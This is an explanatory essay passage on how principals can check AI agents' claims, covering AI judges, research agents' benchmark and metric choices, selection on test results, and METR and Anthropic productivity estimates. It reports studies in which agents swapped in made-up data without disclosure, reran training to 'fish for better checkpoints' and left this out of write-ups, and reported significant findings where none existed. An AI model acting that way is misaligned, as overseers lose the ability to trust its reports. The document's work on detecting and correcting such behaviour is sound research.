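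These studies suggest that a principal can rely on an agent's self-report when the agent has run the check that decides success and reports its result. The Lean proofs are the only strong example among them.

### A second AI as judge

A principal who cannot check the outcome themselves might ask another AI system to do it. The integrity verdicts on the 135 research papers came from such a judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was also the model behind the most successful agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and list of items. GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the 30, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. They disagreed on eight.

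Asking the same judge again would not have revealed the problem, since each was highly consistent when it graded a paper more than once. No human expert settled the disagreements, so it is not known which judge was closer to the truth. The two set-ups also differed in their software and access to files, so the models may not be the only cause of the disagreements. Both judges rated OpenAI's agents the most reliable, which makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra's verdicts merely favoured its own maker. The second judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with 30 papers that could be due to chance. The ranking of the companies therefore looks better supported than the pass rate of 21 in 135.

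A judge can also miss errors by checking too few claims. Only two or three of the official judge's items per paper tested whether numbers could be traced to their sources, and Claude Opus 5.5 did well on them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran a program to match every number in a paper to its source. It confirmed 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. The program fails to confirm many sound numbers, so the other 86% are not necessarily wrong, but the gap between the agents suggests that the judge overlooked something.

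AI judges can be swayed by the same signs of success that mislead people. Advani tried five AI judges with five kinds of instruction, and none was good at telling true claims of success from false ones. On tau2-bench, the judges relied on confident closing language. A simple program that compared the words agents used did much better, but such a program must learn from earlier cases of the same kind with known outcomes. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave an AI system the evidence their human annotators had seen, it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers.

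Better instructions help somewhat. Kaddour and colleagues told their reviewers to look for bugs instead of asking whether the code was correct, which reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a faulty fix an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would discard the new information. With GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the new instructions lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so they did not help distinguish the two.

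Yang and colleagues got better results by giving the judge a narrower task. They gave GPT-6 Astra an agent's report, the session record and a guide to common kinds of false claim. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they simply asked whether it could find any, and raised fewer false alarms. This works only if the record contains the answer. In the hidden version of Park and Choi's pilot, the judge could read the whole page and every change to it, but still rejected three of the eight edits that raised sign-ups, because nothing it could read showed how users would respond.

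## AI agents that choose their own tests, runs and analyses

An AI agent can report every number accurately and still mislead if it chose which numbers to report. Agents that do research can pick the benchmark, the metric, the training run and the statistical analysis, and they can repeat an experiment far more easily than a person can.

As with fund managers' choices of index, an agent's careless choices can make its performance look better or worse than it is, while choices that depend on the results make it look better. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the results or the order of the options and checking whether the agent's choice changes.

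### Which benchmarks research agents pick

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran such experiments on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out a machine learning project from idea to finished paper. Both date from 2025 and use models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the rates may differ today.

The tests used strings of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might accept only strings with exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape. Luo and colleagues invented the task so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data. They built 20 benchmarks, each slightly harder than the one before, gave them random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. Each name had a "best score so far" beside it, which was higher for the easier benchmarks. They then asked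 the systems to choose four benchmarks.

Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty when choosing benchmarks. It took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and in 79.6% of runs when the researchers removed the scores. Since the list was in random order, the agent was choosing carelessly, not picking benchmarks to make its results look better.

The AI Scientist v2 did respond to the scores. Each difficulty level contained four of the 20 benchmarks, so a system choosing at random would pick each level about 20% of the time.

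| Difficulty | Share of choices, scores shown | Share of choices, no scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

Luo and colleagues describe this as a bias towards easier benchmarks. A system will probably score well on an easy benchmark, but so did the best earlier method, and a new method can beat a score of 95% by at most five percentage points. The preference therefore raises the system's own score more reliably than its reported gain over earlier methods. The AI Scientist v2 also chose its benchmarks before running any experiments, so it could not have been exploiting lucky results.

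The choice of metric was similarly careless. Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally suitable measures of accuracy, one weighted towards strings with many different shapes and the other towards strings with many colours. They then corrupted some of the test answers so that one measure came out lower. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs in which the instructions listed it first, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. When the instructions listed the colour measure first, it reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape measure, which was higher, in the other three. Those three runs look like selective reporting, but the order of the measures in the instructions explains far more of the pattern than the results do.

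The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead, such as the training loss. The experiment can't show whether those substitutes made its results look better.

Luo and colleagues tested whether The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory peeked at test answers, and found instead that both sometimes replaced the data they were given, which is a more serious problem. The test gave random wrong answers to 20% or 30% of the test cases, so that no honest method could score much above 80% or 70%. Neither system showed any sign of peeking. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs and 97% in a fourth, having replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory switched data in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. In its logs, it recorded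 faster training or prototyping as the reason. The switch gained it little, since it scored 71% and 66% in those runs against a ceiling of 70%, which suggests that Agent Laboratory, at least, switched data for convenience. A principal who read a paper that omitted the switch would have believed that the score came from the benchmark they had supplied.

### Choosing an experiment by its test score

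Machine learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a model on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose between versions, and measure the chosen version once on the third (the test set). If they use the test set to choose between versions, the winning score is partly luck, as is an improvement measured against whichever of several baselines makes it look largest.

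Both systems run several experiments and have a built-in judge that chooses which to pursue. Luo and colleagues collected five experiments from each of 20 projects, picked so that the ones that did best in training and validation also did best on the test set. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst test score, and changed nothing else. A judge that ignored test scores would have made the same choices before and after the reversal.

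| Experiment the judge chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Since only the test scores changed, they must have caused the shift. This is selection on results, but it isn't evidence of a wish to flatter. The systems' designers let the judge see the test scores, and it used them. The designers could prevent this by hiding the scores until the system has chosen.

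The experiment does not measure how much this inflates the published scores. The inflation depends largely on the size of the test set. Suppose five versions of a model are all 70% accurate and the chance errors in their scores are independent. On a test set of 10,000 cases, the size used here, the best of the five scores would be about 0.5 percentage points too high on average. It would be 1.7 points too high on 1,000 cases and 5.3 points too high on 100. Versions tested on the same cases share some of their chance error, so the real inflation would be smaller.

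The finished paper leaves out the discarded experiments, so its readers cannot see the selection. Luo and colleagues tested how much more an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find when it had the logs and code as well as the paper. It looked for four faults: badly chosen benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and selection on test results. For each fault, it examined 200 projects, half of which had the fault. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code added. The share of cases of selection on test results that it found rose from 32% to 67%.

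Even with the logs and code, the auditor flagged 30% of the sound projects as faulty. If only one project in ten had a fault, about 22% of the flagged projects would be faulty. A principal can use an audit like this to choose which projects to examine more closely, but not to replace that examination. The researchers had to insert some of the faults by hand because the systems rarely produced them, and faults that arise naturally may be harder or easier to spot.

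### Repeating a training run until chance helps

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test of stronger agents by the research group Epoch AI. It measures whether an agent can invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers recently published. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing technique to beat. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, so neither could influence the standard Epoch would hold it to.

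Both agents struggled to make progress and began to repeat almost identical training runs. The results of such runs vary by chance, so an agent that keeps the best one can make a useless technique look helpful, much as developers could with private test versions on Chatbot Arena.

Fable 5 reported an improvement, but Owen and Bye found none once they excluded the benefit of the reruns. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But Sol's technique also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of its method. The difference between the two figures therefore reflects more than selection. Even the 15% seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to, not from a new idea.

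This is the strongest evidence so far that agents sometimes know that a choice makes their results look better than they are. The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores, and carried on. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model from different points in training. In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent. An agent set on deceiving its principal might have kept the plan out of its transcript.

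The write-ups also described the new techniques in detail, although the techniques had little effect, and barely acknowledged the work they drew on. Newer models gave even less credit. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but its write-up never mentioned SDPO. A reader comparing Astra's result with the technique that Epoch supplied would credit Astra with the whole difference, when much of the credit belonged to SDPO's inventors.

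InnovationEval has so far covered one research problem and a handful of agents, so it can't show how common this behaviour is.

### Significant findings where nothing happened

An agent has even more choice in statistical analysis, and each analysis it could choose may be sound. Analysts usually judge a finding by its p-value, which is the chance of getting evidence at least as strong if there is no real effect. By convention, a finding is significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, so someone who chooses the analysis before seeing the data will get a false significant finding 5% of the time when there is no real effect.

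In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) studied an agent that sees the data before choosing which finding to report. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants, and randomly assigned half of them to the programme. Each trial had data on nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and health, measured six and 12 months later. The programme had no effect on any of them. The researchers told the agent that a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" for its next study and invited it to explore the data. They also asked it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

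OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding 98% of the time, and its GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 74% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 54%.

Nine outcomes measured at two dates give 18 possible tests. If their results were independent, an agent that ran each test once and reported the best would find a significant result in 60% of trials. To reach 98%, it would need about 76 independent tests. The agents could run many more than 18 by analysing subgroups, such as parents or one of the four sites, or by adjusting for different characteristics.

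A reviewer who checked the chosen analysis would probably have found nothing wrong with it. In a related experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's chosen analyses on fresh data with no effects. The analyses gave significant results between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, as they should, so the error came entirely from how Luna chose them.

These rates apply to agents instructed to report a finding, which puts some pressure on them to produce one. The researchers did not give human analysts the same instructions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better.

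### How much to raise the p-value

Suppose the agent reports analysis q with a p-value of u, and there is no real effect. If the agent had fixed q in advance, the chance of a p-value as low as u would be u itself. But the principal sees q only because the agent chose it, so the relevant chance is the one among datasets on which the agent would choose q. Bayes' rule gives it:

Pr(p ≤ u | agent chooses q) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(agent chooses q | p ≤ u) / Pr(agent chooses q)

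The first term on the right is u. Gunsilius and colleagues call the rest the selection multiplier, λ(u), so:

corrected p-value = u × λ(u)

The multiplier, λ, is how often the agent chooses the analysis when the data favour it at least as strongly as they did here, divided by how often it chooses the analysis overall. If the choice doesn't depend on the results, λ is 1 and the p-value doesn't change. If the agent is twice as likely to choose the analysis when the data favour it this strongly as it is overall, λ is 2 and the p-value doubles.

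Suppose an agent chooses an analysis with a probability of one minus its p-value. It then chooses the analysis half the time overall, but 97.5% of the time when the p-value is 0.05 or less. Correcting a p-value of 0.05 for this selection means multiplying it by 97.5/50, or 1.95, which gives 0.0975. A reader who trusted the uncorrected p-value would be wrong almost 10% of the time instead of 5%.

A multiplier calculated for one p-value can't simply be applied to another. In this example λ(u) is 2 − u, which falls as u rises, but in one of the real applications below, the multiplier was higher at 0.05 than at 0.025.

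### Replaying the agent

To find λ, the principal needs to know what the agent would have chosen if the data had been different. A human analyst can't forget the first dataset and start again, but an AI agent can start afresh as often as the principal likes. Gunsilius and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. The agent analyses the full data and hands over the code for its chosen analysis.
2. The researcher draws many smaller random samples from the data and runs that code on each one. The samples on which the p-value is as low as the reported one, or lower, count as favourable.
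3. Fresh copies of the agent receive the original instructions and one sample each, some favourable and some not.
4. Each copy commits to its own analysis, then sees the original one and judges whether the two are the same.

They applied this to survey data on 154,921 people in 46 countries. Luna's task was to study how immigration relates to public support for welfare. It reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less likely to say governments should support the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.0123. The researchers then ran fresh copies of Luna on samples of 16 countries, and the copies chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable samples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%).

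If there were no effect, 1.23% of datasets would be favourable, so the overall rate would be 0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4%, or about 6.5%. Dividing 15.8% by the unrounded rate gives a multiplier of 2.42, which raises the p-value from 0.0123 to 0.0299. Luna's choice clearly depended on the results, but the finding remained statistically significant after the correction.

Replaying the agent directly measures how much its choice of analysis depended on the results, so the principal doesn't need to know how many analyses the agent chose from.

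The correction worked well in tests where the researchers knew the truth. To allow for the limited number of replays, they counted a finding as significant only if the upper confidence limit of its corrected p-value was below 0.05. In the simulated trials, this cut Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. They also tested it on data from three published economics studies, shuffling who received the treatment or adding a fictitious one so that there was again nothing to find. On this data, Luna's rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%.

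### What the correction assumes and costs

Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the agent implements its analysis correctly, describes it truthfully and judges correctly whether two analyses match. They call this assumption "trust your agent". It is a strong assumption, because agents often misreport their work. But the method needs only a short description of a single analysis, which can be checked against the code. In one application, the researchers had a stronger model review the matches.

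The method also corrects only for the agent's choices. If a person reads the first results and then rewrites the instructions, the replays will not account for that selection.

This method requires the agent to repeat its choice of analysis often enough for the researcher to measure the rate. In the simulated trials, Luna's copies repeated the original choice on 10.1% of favourable samples and 0.31% of the others. In 19 of 99 trials, no copy repeated it. The method gives no estimate in those trials, and the researchers treated the findings as not significant. This is likely to happen more often when the instructions are vaguer.

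Replays on smaller samples also assume that the agent's choice depends on the results at least as strongly in those samples as in the full data. A pattern the agent notices among 2,000 participants may be invisible among 200, and the replays would then understate the selection, however many were run. The samples must also consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries, which rules out a series of connected figures like a fund's monthly returns.

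Replays take a lot of time. The researchers used 240 or 640 replays for each simulated trial, 1,000 for the immigration study and 3,000 for a study of the minimum wage. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it.

The correction also misses real effects. In another set of simulated trials, the employment programme did raise employment, and the researchers recorded how often each approach gave a significant result.

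| True rise in employment | Analysis fixed in advance | Luna's own p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 78.8% | 100% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99.0% | 100% | 87.9% |

Luna's perfect record means little, because Luna reported a significant result almost as often when there was no effect. The correction missed the smaller effect in half of the trials, partly because in 12 of those 99 trials Luna had picked an outcome the programme did not change. The correction suits principals who want the agent to explore. A principal who already knows which outcome matters will do better to fix the analysis in advance, which needs no replays and finds more real effects.

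### Agents that correct themselves

Some agents try to correct for having run many tests, often by multiplying the p-value by the number of tests. When Sol studied the effect of a minimum wage rise on employment in fast-food restaurants, it counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Replaying Sol instead gave a corrected p-value of 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The count can be too high because it gives full weight to tests that may have had little influence on the final choice, and too low because it omits analyses that the agent would have tried if the data had looked different. Across samples of the same restaurants, copies of Sol counted from six to 194 tests and settled on a total of 129 different analyses.

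In the simulated trials with no effects, Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 corrected nearly all of their significant findings, typically for more than 300 tests. Luna corrected 58% of its own. But none of the four submitted the corrected p-value as the finding's official figure, and only 7% to 25% of their reports on significant findings gave it in the opening. An agent that mentions its correction further down does disclose the search, but a busy principal will look first at the uncorrected p-value, which makes the finding look stronger.

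### Selection without a motive

In the immigration study, Luna's instructions came from a fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted the "most compelling finding" for a policy brief. Luna tested six outcomes, all of which suggested that immigration reduces support for welfare, and led with the one that had "the clearest negative estimate". That finding hurt the think tank's cause, so Luna cannot have been trying to please it. In its log, Luna described the extra tests as "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but the replays showed that its choice did depend on the results. A principal who relied on the log would have been misled, though Luna may have misjudged its own behaviour.

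Claude Sonnet 4.6 was easier to push towards a political conclusion than the newer models Sonnet 5.5 and Luna. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave it an anti-immigration persona, it reported significant harm to support for welfare in 13 of 18 runs. With a pro-immigration persona, it reported a significant benefit in 9 of 19. Sonnet 5.5 and Luna never reported a significant result that suited their persona. Newer models may therefore resist a client's politics while still favouring results that look significant.

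The minimum wage study shows how sensible choices can add up to a biased result. The data came from 410 restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. The researchers asked Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. Its decisions included how to measure employment, such as by counting heads or converting part-time staff into full-time equivalents. Luna's copies chose each measure at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result. But they used one measure 39% of the time even when another would have given a more significant result. An AI reviewer judged 98.5% of their analyses to be methodologically sound. Luna seems to have chosen among defensible options and favoured those that suited its goal, much as the teachers' unions and school boards did with their lists of comparable districts.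 Its multiplier of 1.72 raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043.

Sonnet 5.5 did the same task with a multiplier of almost exactly 1, so there was nothing to correct. In one run it declined to lead with its strongest result, explaining that it had looked at about 30 results and that choosing the one with the lowest p-value "would overstate the evidence". Its multiplier was still only 1.01 when the researchers disguised the data, which suggests it wasn't just repeating a known answer. That had been a possibility because it had mentioned the original study, a famous one by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, in 18.7% of its runs.

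The same model reported a significant finding in 74% of the trials in which nothing had happened. A principal who concluded from the restaurant test that the model does not select its results would have been wrong about the employment programme.

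## Estimates of what would have happened without the AI

People who use AI at work often have no index, earlier price or rival's result to compare the AI's results with. Someone then has to estimate how the work would have gone without the AI. That may be the worker, the company that makes the AI, or the AI itself.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested such estimates in a randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

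Each developer listed real jobs their project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none, but mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the jobs before the flip, they could not appear more productive with AI by splitting one job into several.

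They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured in the trial | 19% longer |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the direction is more certain than the size.

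The developers recorded their own working times, so they probably misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. A task that would take 60 minutes without AI took about 71 minutes with it. A developer who knew that and still believed AI had saved 20% must have thought the task would otherwise have taken 89 minutes. That estimate is almost 50% too high, and a developer relying on it would report that AI saved 18 minutes when it had added 11.

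Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. They still got the direction of AI's effect wrong.

In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also found evidence that the developers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown, and they warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

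### When developers avoid working without AI

The tools have improved a great deal since then. METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

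METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

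Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 60% on the other three, and the developer submits only the seven. The trial will measure a saving of 5%, although the average over all ten is 21.5%. It understates the saving because the missing tasks are the ones where AI helped most. An agent that reports only its successes causes the same kind of error in the opposite direction.

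If developers held a task back before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, the comparison was still fair for the remaining tasks. But some developers also abandoned tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. This makes the comparison less reliable, because the finished tasks in the two groups may no longer be alike. Other developers ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

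*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates how much the missing tasks and developers could matter. It finds a speedup of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much faster.

The 19% slowdown therefore describes the tools of early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. Developers are likely to keep misjudging the tools' effect, because even with a better tool they can't see how long the work would have taken without it.

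### What staff and code counts suggest

Workers make the same kind of judgment when they answer surveys. Respondents to METR's May 2026 survey said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the measure, and had made them three times as fast. METR expects the gain in speed to overstate the gain in value. Respondents also thought, in retrospect, that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. In the same period, the developers in METR's trial were slower with AI but thought they were faster. The trial is a reason to doubt the survey but does not refute it, because the two groups did different work and answered different questions.

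Employees of AI companies give higher figures. When Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were the best models available, Anthropic staff reported a 50% productivity boost. Anthropic later reported a fourfold gain with its Mythos model. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, interprets that claim to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between its current position and one in which its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered so large a gain very unlikely.

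Part of the disagreement is about what people mean by productivity. An engineer who writes code four times as fast, but spends half the day on tasks that AI doesn't speed up, gets through the day's work only 1.6 times as fast. In a May 2026 review, METR concluded that a staff survey Anthropic had used in a report on its models' risks provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR cited the survey's size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers.

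Counting code doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to argue that the figure still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

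Last year's output is a useful baseline only if a unit of output is still worth the same. Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. METR's first trial gives reason for caution about that assumption, because developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, yet took longer to finish.

### Asking Claude how long the work would have taken

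Anthropic has also had Claude estimate the missing figure. Claude reads a conversation in which it helped someone with a task and estimates how long a person would have needed without AI. Anthropic compares this with the time that the person and Claude took together:

time-savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

Anthropic applied this method to 100,000 conversations. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*, Anthropic found that work that would take a person about 90 minutes took about 18 minutes with Claude, or roughly 80% less time.

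Anthropic checked Claude's time estimates on software tasks that had both developers' estimates and records of the time spent. Claude ranked the tasks from shortest to longest almost as well as the developers, who knew the work. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' estimates. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

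This is a real test, but it leaves the 80% figure largely unconfirmed. Someone who thought every task would take twice as long as it does would still rank the tasks correctly but would greatly exaggerate the time saved. The developers in METR's trial also ranked tasks fairly well. A test on software tasks also doesn't show how well Claude can judge the time a teacher needs to plan a lesson or a lawyer needs to draft a contract.

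The time with AI is uncertain too. In a passage that 3DTested quotes, Anthropic acknowledges that its method leaves out time people spend on the task outside the conversation, and so may overstate the gain. Suppose a task is estimated to take 90 minutes without AI and takes 18 minutes in the chat, a saving of 80%. If the user then spends 30 minutes checking and correcting the result, the total is 48 minutes and the saving falls to 47%. If the task would also have taken only an hour without AI, the saving is 20%.

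Anthropic's employees said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. If the same were true of 100 average conversations, the method would give an estimated saving of 120 hours, but people would have saved about 80. The extra work may be worth doing, but its value does not depend on how long it would have taken by hand.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a different figure, the share of its AI research and development work led by Claude. It estimated that share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

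The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The test of time estimates on software tasks does not validate it, because deciding who led a piece of research differs from estimating how long a task takes. AI judges can also mistake a confident account of the work for evidence, as they did with agents' claims of success.

Even an accurate figure for Claude's share of the work would not measure the value it adds. Suppose Anthropic's staff used to do 100 units of research a month. If they now do 74 and Claude does 26, Claude's share is 26% and the company produces as much research as before. If they still do 100 and Claude adds 35, its share is also 26%, but the company produces 35% more. The value added depends on what the staff would have done without Claude and what they now do with the time it saves.

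It also depends on how the company divides research into tasks and weights them. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes tracking the automation of AI research in the style of O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks. A fixed list would make it harder for a company's share to rise just because its AI was doing many small jobs that nobody had bothered with before.

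### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR study its research from the inside, which gave outsiders an assessment besides Anthropic's own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither sought nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

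METR used Anthropic's rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025 as its baseline. It estimated that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as that, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Its main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

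| Comparison | Rate of progress since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The range of estimates across methods is even wider than the confidence interval, so a reader who saw only one analysis could have concluded that progress had barely changed or had almost tripled. Because METR published the range, it could not exploit the choice of method.

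METR got a lower figure when it included other developers, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, or the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low. If those scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from the low baseline.

The estimate also depends on data that only Anthropic had. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared.

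### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI, such as more staff or better ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

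If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would have been 1.2 times as fast as before. By this rough calculation, AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, rather than twice as fast. With the same 80%, METR's lower and upper figures of 1.3 and 3 imply speedups from AI of about 1.2 and 2.1 times.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. AI could still be accelerating the work a lot, because it can speed up researchers without replacing them.

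Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's conclusion to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a factor of two to three to allow for uncertainty.
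2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, doubling labour alone raises progress only by the square root of two. Labour must therefore become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so the gain must keep growing to maintain the pace. Cotra concludes that it may now be about tenfold.

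Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the acceleration used as an input. If compute and algorithms each supplied half of earlier progress, an overall acceleration of two requires a ninefold gain in labour after the second step, while an acceleration of 1.4 requires only about a threefold gain. Cotra also stresses that the tenfold figure is very uncertain.

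### Conclusions without most of the evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions, though METR could state the conclusions freely. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, they also include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

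Readers can therefore examine the 1.9 but not the 80%. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help rival developers. This reason is plausible and would apply whether or not the evidence was favorable to the company, so readers can't infer much from the redactions. METR's account is still worth more than a company's unsupported statement, because METR saw the evidence and disclosed what kinds of information it had to leave out. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

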